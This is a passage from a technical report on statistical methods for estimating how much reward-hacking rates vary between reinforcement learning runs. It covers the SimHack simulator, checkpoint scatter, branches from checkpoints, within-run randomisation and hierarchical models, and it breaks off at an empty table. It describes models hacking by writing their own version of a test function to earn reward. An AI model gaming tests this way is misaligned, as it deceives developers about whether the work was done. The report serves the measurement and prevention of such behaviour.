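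Zhao and colleagues also found that the clusters were not an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong, because the clusters remained when they measured the probabilities the models gave to the right answers. However, the distribution of pretraining loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer who compared only the loss would have missed the clusters.

These experiments replace whole layers, which is a bigger disturbance than changing the order of the prompts, so they aren't replicates of a reinforcement learning recipe. The larger Qwen model also trained for five passes through the data while the smaller one had two, which may explain part of the difference between them.

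However, scores from different seeds can cluster in reinforcement learning. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on Countdown puzzles. Four seeds of the standard recipe scored 43.2%, 47.0%, 7.7% and 7.7%, so no run was near the mean of 26.4% (standard deviation 21.6 points). When they instead gave the model problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, no seed scored below 19.2%, which suggests that changing the recipe can remove a cluster as well as shift the average.

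If a share $q$ of runs settles at a high level $H$ and the rest at a low level $L$, the clusters alone produce a standard deviation of

$$(H-L)\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

which is largest when $q$ is one half and small when nearly every run ends up in the same cluster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run either finds an exploit and hacks in 60% of attempts or never hacks.

| Share of runs that find the exploit | Standard deviation of the hacking rate | Chance that ten runs all have the same outcome |
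|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 points | 90% |
| 10% | 18 points | 35% |
| 50% | 30 points | 0.2% |
| 90% | 18 points | 35% |
| 99% | 6 points | 90% |

If the share of runs that hack rises from 1% at small scale to 50% at large scale, ten small replicates would probably show no spread, while each large run would be equally likely to hack or not. If the share rises from 10% to 90%, the standard deviation stays at 18 points even though most runs now hack. Tracking the share of runs in each cluster across sizes, along with the spread inside each cluster, is better than comparing overall standard deviations.

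### SimHack

*SimHack*, from October 2026, simulates a larger model's training to predict when the model will start to hack. It uses small runs to learn rules for how behaviour changes after each step, then applies them to the larger model's own starting behaviour. It does not copy the onset or the spread directly from the small runs.

The main experiment used 992 programming problems. The prompt told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and passing that version earned the same reward as passing the real tests. The method works as follows:

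1. Train a model with 0.6 billion weights ten times with one recipe, and label every answer as correct, hacking or other.
2. Sample 1,024 answers per problem from the larger model before any reinforcement learning. This gives its starting probability of each behaviour on each problem.
3. Simulate a training step by choosing the problems that the new recipe would use and drawing random behaviours from the current probabilities.
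4. Update the probabilities according to which behaviours earned more reward than the other answers to the same problem.
5. Repeat until the end of training and record the onset, the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.
6. Run the simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

The update in the fourth step is the part that the simulator learns. Let $\Delta_{i,t}$ be the change so far in the log-odds of one behaviour on problem $i$, relative to "other". Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

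$$\Delta_{i,t+1} = \Delta_{i,t} + \eta_t\,(A_{i,t}\Delta_{i,t} + b_{i,t})$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. The term with $A_{i,t}$ strengthens or weakens a change that has already begun, and $b_{i,t}$ adds a new push. Both depend on the answers drawn in that step, including answers to other problems, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on the rest.

The study tested the predictions on eight recipes for a model with 4 billion weights and ran each recipe ten times. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. For comparison, the study randomly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used five to predict the median onset of the other five. The simulator's average error was 11.3%, while predictions from five real runs had an error of 23.5%.

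A simulation can predict better than real runs of the same recipe because a median of five runs is noisy. Suppose the study had used averages, and the two halves of the ten runs had averages $a$ and $b$. Using $a$ to predict $b$ gives an error of $|a-b|$, and using the average of all ten runs gives exactly half that. The simulator's error was about half that of the five runs, so it predicted roughly as well as the centre of all ten would have, even though it was fitted to a smaller model.

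The evidence on spread is weaker. The study also predicted the 20th percentile of the onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have started hacking. The simulator's loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for estimates from five real runs, and the simulator did worse than those estimates on three of the eight recipes. Five runs give a poor estimate of a 20th percentile, so matching their accuracy is weak evidence that the simulator predicts it well. The method was therefore much better at predicting the typical onset than the early ones, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop a run before hacking spreads.

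When a run never reached the onset, the study recorded its onset as the last step of training, although the true onset could be much later or never come. This makes the spread look smaller than it is. It also made the recipe with a lower learning rate very easy to predict. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on that recipe, probably because nearly all the real and simulated runs reached the last step without an onset. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. A developer should report the number of runs without an onset separately.

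The simulator can only predict results for recipes that draw on the same pool of problems, because it learns separate effects for each problem. A frontier developer who adds new tasks for the large run would have no small-scale data on them. The method also needs a detector for the hack and some sign of it in the starting model. If a behaviour never appears in the 1,024 answers to a problem, the simulator gives it a small preset probability, and the predicted onset of a very rare exploit could depend heavily on that value.

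The increase in scale was also modest. The larger model had about seven times as many weights as the smaller one, and training updated only adapters in both. A run of the larger model took about 49 GPU-hours on A100 chips, while the longest ScaleRL run took 100,000 GPU-hours on newer chips. The result supports transfer across a small increase in scale, for a known exploit on known problems.

### Extrapolate the spread and test the conclusion

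A developer with replicates at several sizes can estimate how the spread changes:

1. Run replicates at three or more sizes, as far apart as the budget allows. Keep the model family and the rest of the recipe the same, and train each size to the same stage.
2. Plot every outcome before computing a standard deviation. If the runs form clusters, follow the share in each cluster instead.
3. Use the same number of test prompts and answers at every size, and subtract the evaluation noise. Otherwise a constant amount of noise can hide a fall in the spread.
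4. If the average rate changes a lot with size, convert each run's rate to log-odds first.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the standard deviation against the logarithm of compute, and extend it to the large run with its error.
6. Repeat the conclusion with the spread doubled and tripled.

The error in the fifth step is usually very large. In an invented example, the large run took 102,400 GPU-hours and the five existing replicates took 1,600 each. The developer adds five runs at 400 GPU-hours and five at 100. The standard deviation is 1.6 points at 100 GPU-hours, 1.2 at 400 and 0.9 at 1,600. The spread seems to fall by a quarter each time compute quadruples, and the line predicts 0.4 points for the large run.

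Measure size in quadruplings of compute, so that the replicates are at $x = 0$, 1 and 2 and the large run is at $x = 5$. The natural logarithm of a standard deviation from five runs has a variance $v$ of about 0.16. The variance of the line's prediction at $x = 5$ is

$$v\left[\frac{1}{3} + \frac{(5-1)^2}{(0-1)^2+(1-1)^2+(2-1)^2}\right] = 0.16 \times 8.33 \approx 1.34$$

The standard error is 1.16 on the logarithmic scale, so the 95% range extends by a factor of almost ten in each direction, from about 0.04 to 3.7 points. Twenty runs at each size would reduce the factor to about 2.6 but use 41% as much compute as the large run. Both ranges are valid only if the straight line continues over a 64-fold increase in compute, which it would not do if a new exploit or instability appeared.

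The apparent fall in spread isn't significant either. If the developer assumes that the spread is the same at every size, pooling the 15 runs gives an estimate of 1.3 points, with a range of 0.9 to 2.1. This range is much narrower than the extrapolated one only because of that assumption.

Doubling and tripling the spread shows how much the conclusion depends on this assumption. The table starts from the 0.9-point spread the developer measured in the first replicates. Its figures are based on a bell curve, with the large run's 6% level taken as exact and nothing else known about the recipe's average.

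| Between-run standard deviation at large scale | Chance that the recipe average is above 8% | Chance that another large run settles above 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 points, as measured | 1% | 6% |
| 1.8 points, doubled | 13% | 22% |
| 2.7 points, tripled | 23% | 30% |

At 0.9 points, the developer could reasonably say that the recipe keeps hacking below 8% on average, but at 1.8 points the evidence is too weak to say so. The developer can't dismiss a doubling as far-fetched, because the spread of pass rates in the Meta study differed by a factor of about two between its two sizes, and the invented extrapolation allows much larger changes. The developer should therefore state that the claim holds only if large runs vary about as little as small ones.

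## Get evidence about repetition from inside the large run

Small replicates leave the developer relying on an assumption about scale. The large run is already the right size, so the developer can also look within it for evidence about how other runs would turn out. They can use the scatter of its checkpoints as a stand-in for the spread between runs, restart it from a saved checkpoint with new randomness, or randomise part of the recipe while it trains. None of these methods recovers the whole between-run standard deviation, but each takes much less compute than repeating the run.

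### Checkpoint scatter as a proxy

Subtracting a run's mean from its checkpoints removes the run effect. The remaining scatter can therefore indicate the between-run spread only if other evidence shows that the two are correlated.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested whether variation within a single pretraining run predicts variation between repeated runs. They trained 20 language models with about 1 billion weights each. Ten runs differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the data. For each run, they averaged the benchmark scores of the last 20 checkpoints, and they took the standard deviation of these averages across each set of ten runs. They compared it with checkpoint scatter, the standard deviation of the last 20 checkpoints' scores within a run, dividing both by the mean score. Across benchmarks, checkpoint scatter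 predicted the spread from starting weights with an R² of 0.82 and the spread from data order with an R² of 0.86. They therefore recommend using checkpoint scatter to estimate noise when retraining is too expensive.

This is good evidence that benchmarks with jumpy training curves also tend to vary more between seeds. It doesn't show that the spread between runs is the same size as the scatter within one run. R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever its slope, so it would be just as high if the spread between runs were always three times the scatter or a third of it.

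A high R² could appear without any run effect. Suppose the checkpoints of a run scatter independently around a level that is the same in every run. The average of 20 checkpoints then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, of the scatter, so benchmarks with more scatter would also have more spread between runs. If neighbouring checkpoints are correlated, the average fluctuates even more.

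The benchmarks also vary widely in noise, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, which also has about 1 billion weights, the scatter ranged from 0.4% of the mean score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, to 54% on a set of mathematics problems. With a range that wide, R² could stay high even if the ratio between the two kinds of spread differed by a factor of two from one benchmark to the next. A developer with one training signal needs that ratio and can't get it from the correlation.

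The developer could use the small replicates to measure the ratio of between-run standard deviation to checkpoint scatter. In the invented example, the replicates' between-run standard deviation was about 0.9 points. If their checkpoints scattered by 1.2 points, as in the large run, the ratio is 0.75. If the large run's checkpoints had scattered by 2.4 points instead, the developer would raise its estimate of the between-run standard deviation at that scale to 1.8 points. But an estimate from five replicates is very rough, and the true ratio could be anything from near zero to about 2.7.

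The ratio would also have to be the same at large scale. Heineman and colleagues report the scatter for OLMo 2 models at four sizes. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was 1.0%, 2.3%, 0.6% and 1.2% of the mean score, from the smallest model to the largest. Unless the between-run spread changed in proportion, the ratio varied with size.

Another reason to doubt that the pretraining result applies to reward hacking is that Heineman and colleagues measured knowledge, mathematics and coding, which pretraining generally improves gradually, whereas hacking can depend on whether a run happens to find an exploit. In the earlier invented case, half of all runs find an exploit and then hack in 60% of attempts. The standard deviation between runs is 30 percentage points, but a run that missed the exploit has a hacking rate of zero at every checkpoint, so its checkpoints show no scatter.

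### A variance formula that needs one run

For some classifiers, a formula predicts how much test scores will vary between runs from the error rate of a single run. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, derived it for tasks with two possible answers. If the error rate is $\text{err}$ and the test has $n$ examples, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error across runs}) \approx \frac{\text{err}}{2n}$$

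A classifier that is wrong on 20% of 1,000 examples should therefore have a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs.

The formula assumes that the runs are *calibrated* as a group. If 30% of runs label certain pictures "cat", then 30% of those pictures really are cats. Take an example that a share $q$ of runs assigns to class A. By calibration, the right answer is A with probability $q$. In that case a share $1-q$ of runs gets it wrong, and otherwise a share $q$ does. The expected error is

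$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

Whichever answer is right, the variance of the error across runs is $q(1-q)$, half the expected error. If a run's errors on different examples are independent, averaging over $n$ examples gives the formula.

Jordan tested it on 511 two-way classification tasks built from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. It predicted the standard deviations with an R² of 0.996. The predicted and observed values agreed in size as well as in order, which is much stronger support than a correlation between two different kinds of spread.

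But the formula describes variation that comes from the finite test set. Different runs misclassify different borderline examples, so equally good models get slightly different scores. The full equation also has a term for the variance of the true error rate, which corresponds to the run effect. The short version omits this term because Jordan found it to be tiny in ordinary image classification. With CIFAR-10's usual ten classes, the accuracy of full-length runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the test set, but Jordan estimates that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.03 points.

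A developer with one run can't check whether the omitted term is small. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

| Model | Standard deviation of test error | Estimated standard deviation of true error |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The finite test contributes about 0.8 points in both rows. An estimate based only on that contribution would be nearly right for the smaller model but would give little more than a third of the real spread for the larger one. Jordan also found at least six times as much variance when the test pictures were of a different kind from the training pictures. That matters here because developers often look for hacking on tasks unlike those in training.

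The formula doesn't apply to a hacking rate, because a hack is something the model does rather than a guess at a label, so there is no right answer for the runs to be calibrated against. Jordan's companion estimator is more useful to a developer with small replicates. It estimates the true between-run variance by taking the variance of the total score across runs and subtracting what independent variation on each test item would produce.

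### The argument for a single seed

Verma argues that one seed can be enough when variation within a trial is small, based on measurements of how many of a fast helper's drafted tokens a model accepts. The standard deviation between prompts was 0.082, and varying the sampling temperature changed the result by at most 1.6 percentage points. Verma computed one error bound by resampling the prompts and another from the spread across temperatures, then used the larger to report the result as accurate to about ±2 points without running a second seed.

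All the prompts and temperatures used the same trained weights, so their agreement can't show how a newly trained helper would perform. The argument therefore applies only to model claims and doesn't support a recipe claim about hacking. This fits Verma's exclusion of accuracy gains from reinforcement learning.

### Branches from a saved checkpoint

A *branch* is a continuation started from a saved checkpoint with new randomness. The developer loads the weights and the optimiser's running averages, changes the seed, and trains to the planned end. Three branches over the last tenth of a run use 30% as much compute as the full run, compared with 300% for three replicates.

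The last tenth of the original run can serve as a fourth branch without any extra training, as long as the developer chose the branch point without looking at what happened next. With only three outcomes, the true standard deviation could be up to 6.3 times the estimate, and adding the fourth reduces that to 3.7 times.

Branches include the randomness after the branch point and omit everything before it. Let $Y$ be the final outcome and $\theta_k$ the state of training at the branch point. The variance across full replicates splits into two parts:

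$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \theta_k)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta_k]\big)$$

The first part is the average spread among branches from the same state. The second is the spread caused by replicates reaching different states by step $k$. Branches from one checkpoint can't show this second part.

Branches therefore usually understate the full spread. How much they miss depends on when the differences between runs arise. If every step adds an equal, independent contribution to the variance, branches covering the last tenth of training capture a tenth of the variance, which is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the between-run standard deviation.

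| Branch point | Cost of three branches, relative to the full run | Share of the between-run standard deviation they show |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the way through | 30% | 32% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 150% | 71% |
| Start (full replicates) | 300% | 100% |

The right-hand column would be lower if most differences arise early, for instance because a run either finds an exploit in its first few hundred steps or never does. It would be higher if training tends to erase early differences. Branches can also overstate the spread if, at the chosen checkpoint, the model has just begun to use an exploit that may or may not become common. The formula rules this out only on average over all the states training might have reached.

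Ordinary fluctuation also complicates the comparison. Suppose the last tenth of the invented run contains 25 of its 50 plateau checkpoints, and the developer averages the hacking rate over those 25 in each branch. Even if every branch fluctuates around the same level, these averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.74 points. Fluctuation alone would therefore explain nearly all of a 0.8-point spread among the branches, so that spread would not confirm the 0.9 points from the small replicates. Only a spread well above 0.74 points would suggest that the branches had moved to different levels.

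The developer can estimate how much between-run variation the branches miss by also branching small runs, where full replicates exist for comparison. If branches over the last tenth of a small run show half of the between-run standard deviation, doubling the branches' standard deviation in the large run gives a reasonable first guess at its between-run standard deviation. This guess still relies on small runs, but only for the ratio between the two standard deviations.

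### When training stops being sensitive

Late branches would miss most of the spread if the important differences between runs arise early. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that some do. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then mixed the two final sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the error of each mixture. They called training stable from step $k$ if the error stayed low for every mixture.

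Copies made at the very start usually failed this test, and some mixtures did no better than random guessing. Training became stable after 3% of the run for a small network on CIFAR-10 and after 20% for a larger one on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Later copies had less time left to separate, which could have explained why they were closer. Frankle and colleagues checked this for two of the smaller networks by giving later copies a full-length run after the split, and it made no difference.

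*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) made one tiny change to one copy of a network, with all other randomness removed. Changing one weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions early in training, but not later. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, which seems encouraging for reinforcement learning, since it starts from a pretrained model. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it in language models.

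These results concern where the weights end up, which is a poor guide to how much scores vary. The small CIFAR-10 network was unstable at the start by Frankle and colleagues' test, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three sets of starting weights. Two models could also pass the test on average error and still differ on a rare behaviour such as hacking. The training data in these experiments were fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning a branch that samples one unusual answer trains on different data from then on. Sensitivity may therefore last longer, or return when the model discovers something new.

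### Restarts as accidental branches

Developers of very large models often create branches without meaning to when they restart a run that has gone wrong. During the pretraining of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight model, the loss spiked roughly 20 times. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the developers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that had set off the spike, after which training recovered. Each restart changed both the starting point and the data, so the recoveries alone don't show which change mattered.

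*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) suggests that the state of the model can matter more than the data. In a model with 162 million weights, skipping the offending batch and restoring an earlier state of the optimiser only delayed the spikes, and the paper concludes that the instability lay in the weights and the optimiser. Another run with the same configuration but a different seed didn't spike. Branches from the unstable run would have suggested that the recipe always spikes, which this one full replicate showed to be false.

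*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, documents the same problem at much larger scale. Near step 199,555 in the pretraining of a model with 375 billion weights, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The system restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that got as far as step 199,538 spiked almost immediately. The engineers then restarted from step 196,000, and that attempt got past the steps where the others had spiked. So did four later restarts from the new checkpoint it saved at step 199,500.

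Five of the six attempts from the old checkpoint spiked, and none of the five from the new history did. These rates don't estimate how often the recipe spikes. All the old attempts shared one damaged state, and all the new ones shared the 3,500 steps that had repaired it, so the rates compare only two histories. The restarts also appear to have replayed the same data, which would give them less randomness than a proper branch.

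The final log of such a run omits much of what happened. In the first phase of this model's pretraining, 184 of 267 loss spikes were on branches that the team later discarded. Many were repeats of the same failure, so they aren't 184 independent events, but a developer who analysed only the surviving path would think training had been much more stable than it was. The developer should therefore keep the logs of discarded branches. A replicate would need similar interventions, so the rule for when to restart is also part of the recipe.

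The best-documented restarts in reinforcement learning come from the ScaleRL study's GSPO runs. The 8-billion-weight model recovered after restarting, but Scout, the larger mixture-of-experts model, did not. Khatri and colleagues found no software bug that would explain the instability. The recoveries show that the smaller model's collapse was not inevitable from those checkpoints. The failures on Scout have at least two possible explanations. The checkpoints may already have been damaged, although they looked stable, or GSPO with those settings may nearly always fail on that model. A new run from the starting weights could help distinguish them, but more restarts from the same checkpoints could not.

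### Randomise environments within the run

A developer who wants to know whether a stricter checker reduces hacking can avoid comparing whole runs by applying the checker to a random half of the training environments. (An environment here is one coding task together with its files, tests and checker.)

Suppose, with invented figures for a different run, that there are 1,000 environments and that hacking rates vary between them with a standard deviation of 0.3. The developer assigns 500 at random to the stricter checker and leaves the rest alone. At the end of training, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average hacking rates is

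$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{500} + \frac{0.3^2}{500}} \approx 0.019$$

If the model hacks in 20% of attempts under the old checker and 12% under the stricter one, the difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4.3 to 11.7. In the report's main invented run, where hacking averages 6% and varies less between tasks, a standard deviation of 0.15 would give a standard error of just under 1 percentage point.

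The slow drift that spoils before-and-after comparisons is not a problem here, because both groups go through it at the same time. The developer can also test the difference without modeling the noise, by shuffling the group labels thousands of times and counting how often a difference of 8 points or more appears.

Some details of the set-up matter:

- The developer should count attempted hacks, whether or not they earned reward. Otherwise the stricter checker would seem to work simply because fewer hacks succeed.
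- All the attempts at one task should face the same checker. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others at that task, so mixing checkers within a group would change which attempts it reinforces.
- Tasks from one software project may share an exploit, such as a leaked project history. Assigning whole projects to one checker keeps an exploit from crossing between groups, at some cost in precision. With 50 projects of 20 tasks each and a correlation of 0.2 between tasks in a project, the standard error rises from 0.019 to about 0.042.

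The interval accounts for the random assignment of environments to groups, but not for variation between runs, because all 1,000 environments trained one model. In another run, the model might find an exploit that the stricter checker doesn't catch, and the effect could be zero. Randomisation therefore supports a causal claim only about this run. To extend the claim to the recipe, the developer would need to know how much the effect varies between runs, which they could examine by repeating the split in small replicate runs.

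### Spillover through shared weights

The usual analysis of a randomised experiment assumes that treating one unit doesn't affect the others, as in a drug trial, where one patient's pill doesn't lower another's blood pressure. A training run breaks this assumption because every environment updates the same weights, so what the model learns in one group carries over to the other. This is called *spillover*, and the cross-prompt effects in SimHack are an example.

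Invented figures show how far it can distort the result:

| Share of environments with the stricter checker | Hacking under the old checker | Hacking under the stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| Half | 14% | 10% |
| All | – | 4% |

Using the stricter checker everywhere would cut hacking by 16 points, from 20% to 4%. A run that uses it in a random half of the environments gives only the middle row, where the two groups differ by 4 points. Hacking falls in the old-checker group because the model learns not to hack in the stricter group. It stays above 4% in the stricter group because the model keeps learning to hack in the old-checker group. Sampling more environments would make the 4-point estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 16.

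Spillover would be nearly complete if the model couldn't tell which checker it faced and the tasks were all alike. The two groups would then hack at nearly the same rate however well the stricter checker worked, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the checker does nothing. The difference can also exaggerate the benefit of using the stricter checker everywhere, because a model that recognises that checker may hack less under it and more under the old one.

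Analyzing the one run cannot fill in the table's other rows. Small runs with the checker on none, half and all of the environments would show how large spillover is at that scale.

### Two designs that work with one run

Randomisation within a run works best for measuring the direct effect of each item. Research on privacy and memorisation provides two good templates, because both concern what a language model or classifier retains from particular training examples.

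Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, test whether a training algorithm is as private as its designers promise. The promise, called differential privacy, limits how much including any one example can change the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The auditor flips a coin for each of many examples to decide whether to include it, trains once, and then guesses from the trained model which examples were in. In the simplest form of the guarantee, no method of guessing can be right with a probability above

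$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{1+e^\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ this is 73%. If the promise holds, an auditor who guesses on all of 1,000 examples has less than a 5% chance of getting more than about 754 right. A score of 800 would therefore be strong evidence that the promise is false. Earlier audits typically had to train many models to reach such a conclusion.

This is a rare case in which one run can refute a claim about a recipe. The guarantee limits the probabilities for every example, whatever the other examples are, so the audit doesn't have to assume that there is no spillover. The developer of the invented run has no comparable guarantee to test, because the claim "this recipe keeps hacking below 8%" doesn't limit how much one environment can affect the result. The audit is also one-sided, because a low score may only mean that the auditor guessed badly.

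Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measure how much training on a text improves a model's ability to predict that text. They use difference-in-differences, the method behind the invented laws in Bertrand and colleagues' study. It takes the change for texts the model has just trained on and subtracts the change over the same steps for texts it hasn't trained on:

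$$\text{effect} = (\bar y_{\text{trained, after}} - \bar y_{\text{trained, before}}) - (\bar y_{\text{other, after}} - \bar y_{\text{other, before}})$$

The model's general improvement affects both groups, so it cancels out in the comparison. The comparison is credible because the training data is in random order, so the two groups should otherwise have changed alike. When the method was applied to the openly released Pythia models, the larger models memorised more strongly and for longer.

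The developer could use the same formula for the checker, with each environment's hacking rate before and after the change. If the two rates have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error in the 1,000-environment example falls from 0.019 to 0.012. But the subtraction also removes any effect the checker has on both groups. This helps when measuring memorisation, because researchers want to exclude general improvement, but the shared effect may be most of the checker's benefit.

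### Randomise blocks of time

Some features, such as a sampling temperature or a time limit, apply to the whole system at once. To test one, the developer can divide part of the run into blocks of steps and switch the feature on in a random half of them. Repeated random switching keeps slow drift from lining up with the feature, as it did for the invented laws that switched on and off in random years.

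The number of blocks limits how small the p-value can be and how precisely the difference can be estimated. With six blocks, three of them on, there are 20 possible schedules. Even if the real schedule gives the largest difference, a two-sided test can't produce a p-value below 2/20, or 10%. Eight blocks, four of them on, allow 70 schedules and a smallest p-value of about 3%. With 20 blocks, half of them on, and a standard deviation of 1 point between block averages, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 points.

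Spillover now runs forward in time. If the model learns an exploit while a loose time limit is on, it can still use the exploit when the strict limit returns. The developer can leave out the first part of each block to let short-lived effects fade, but this doesn't help if the model never unlearns the behaviour. Blocks therefore work well for studying quick, reversible effects, such as the effect of temperature on answer length. They are a poor way to find out what causes a model to start hacking, because it starts only once and every later block begins with a model that has already learned how.

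## Combine the evidence and report the uncertainty

The developer in the invented example now has two measures of uncertainty. The plateau average of 6.0% within the large run has a standard error of 0.74 points. The standard deviation between the five small replicates was about 0.9 points, which the developer rounds up to 1.0 because five runs are too few for a more precise estimate.

### Add the two errors

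The large run's average is the recipe average plus the run effect plus an error from fluctuation. If the run effect and the fluctuation are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the recipe average is

$$\sqrt{0.74^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 1.24 \text{ points}$$

The approximate 95% interval is ±2.4 points, about seven times as wide as the textbook interval of ±0.33.

| Assumption | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the recipe average |
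|---|---|---|
| Independent checkpoints, no variation between runs | 0.17 | 6.0% ± 0.33 |
| Correlated checkpoints, no variation between runs | 0.74 | 6.0% ± 1.4 |
| Between-run standard deviation of 1.0, as in the small runs | 1.24 | 6.0% ± 2.4 |
| Twice as large at full scale (2.0) | 2.13 | 6.0% ± 4.2 |
| At the upper limit that five runs allow (2.87) | 2.97 | 6.0% ± 5.8 |

The recipe's average hacking rate is probably below 8%, but the developer can't claim this with 95% confidence, because the 95% interval runs from 3.6% to 8.4% when the between-run standard deviation is 1.0. If the developer knows nothing else about the recipe, the chance that its average is above 8% is about 5%. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 17%, and using the standard deviation's upper limit raises it to 25%.

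Studying the same run more closely would barely narrow the interval, which would still be ±2.0 even if the developer knew the run's level exactly. A second full run that settled at the same level would narrow it to ±1.7, enough to exclude 8% if the between-run standard deviation really is 1.0.

These intervals use the multiplier 1.96, which treats both standard deviations as known. A common correction for estimated variances, the Welch–Satterthwaite formula, gives about 5.5 degrees of freedom here and an interval of ±3.1 for the recipe average. That is narrower than the t interval of ±4.0 for this one run's level, but it should be wider because the recipe average is less certain. With so few effective observations, such multipliers are only a rough guide.

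The intervals also apply only to the developer's own test prompts. A claim about similar coding tasks in general has to include the prompt error of 0.47 points, which widens ±2.4 to ±2.6. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained two kinds of agent on the same 30 seeds and likewise included the error from its choice of test maps only when making claims about new maps.

### The recipe average and the next run

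A developer who plans another run needs to know where that run will settle, and its level will include a run effect of its own. The gap between the new run's level and the old run's measured average has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.74^2 + 2\sigma_b^2}$$

which is 1.60 points when $\sigma_b$ is 1.0. The interval widens from ±2.4 to ±3.1.

Medical researchers meet the same distinction when they pool several trials in a meta-analysis. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares two sets of studies with the same average and the same standard error. The eight real trials in the first set have similar results, but results in the second set, of 80 artificial studies, vary so widely that the next study could have almost any result. In a real example with 14 studies, the interval for the average effect was 0.18 to 0.55, which is clearly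 positive, but the interval for the effect in a new study was −0.12 to 0.84.

Their simple formula for such a prediction interval uses a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of studies minus two, so it needs at least three studies and can't be used with one large run.

At the upper limit of 2.87 points, the interval for another run is ±8.1, or −2.1% to 14.1%. A hacking rate can't be negative, so the normal approximation has failed. The remedy is to compute the interval in log-odds and convert the ends back. The log-odds of 6% is $\ln(0.06/0.94) = -2.75$, and near 6% one percentage point corresponds to

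$$\frac{0.01}{0.06 \times 0.94} \approx 0.177$$

The standard error of 1.24 points becomes 0.22 on the log-odds scale, and the 95% interval is −3.18 to −2.32. Converting each end back to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ gives 4.0% to 9.0%.

| Between-run standard deviation near a 6% rate | Recipe average | Level of another run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 points | 4.0% to 9.0% | 3.5% to 10.0% |
| 2.0 points | 3.0% to 11.8% | 2.3% to 15.0% |
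| 2.87 points | 2.2% to 15.2% | 1.5% to 21.2% |

The intervals now stay above zero and extend further up than down. The chance that the recipe average is above 8% also rises, from 5% to 8% for a standard deviation of 1.0. The choice of scale is therefore an assumption about how runs vary, and the developer should make it before seeing which scale favours the claim. Log-odds is the more natural choice for a rate this close to zero.

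### A model in which the spread changes with scale

Doubling the spread by hand is a crude way to allow for a change in scale. A hierarchical model does it more formally, by putting the small runs and the large run into one calculation with a level for each source of variation. Let $\hat\theta_r$ be the measured plateau of run $r$ in log-odds, $s_r$ its within-run standard error and $\theta_r$ the run's true level. Let $x$ measure scale on the logarithm of compute, with 0 for the small runs and 1 for the large one. Then

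$$\hat\theta_r \sim N(\theta_r, s_r^2) \qquad \theta_r \sim N(\mu_x, \sigma_x^2) \qquad \ln \sigma_x = \alpha + \beta x$$

The first level describes error within a run. In the second, the true levels of runs at one scale follow a bell curve around that scale's recipe average. The third lets the between-run spread grow or shrink with scale, so $e^\beta$ is the spread of large runs divided by the spread of small ones. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) provides some precedent for treating the spread as changeable, since it studies how the variance of a test metric across repeated runs depends on training set size.

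A Bayesian fit also needs a prior for each unknown. The priors for the recipe averages can be very wide, because the developer has data at both scales. The prior for the small-scale spread needs more care. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, recommends a uniform prior on the standard deviation, or a half-t prior (the positive half of a t-distribution) when there are few groups. He also shows serious problems with the inverse-gamma prior, which is also meant to be uninformative. According to *Generalized fiducial inference for normal linear mixed models* (2012), Gelman suggests the uniform prior for five or more groups and explains that with fewer than three, the resulting posterior isn't a valid probability distribution. The five small runs just meet the five-group minimum, but a model fitted to the large run alone would not.

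The data leave the prior for $\beta$ unchanged, because the developer has only one measurement at large scale and the recipe average $\mu_1$ can match it whatever the spread is. The next table shows the effect on the invented example. It centres the small-scale spread on 1.0 points, with the uncertainty of five runs, and centres the change in spread on no change.

| Prior: 95% sure that the spread changes between scales by | 95% interval for the recipe average | Chance that it is above 8% |
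|---|---|---|
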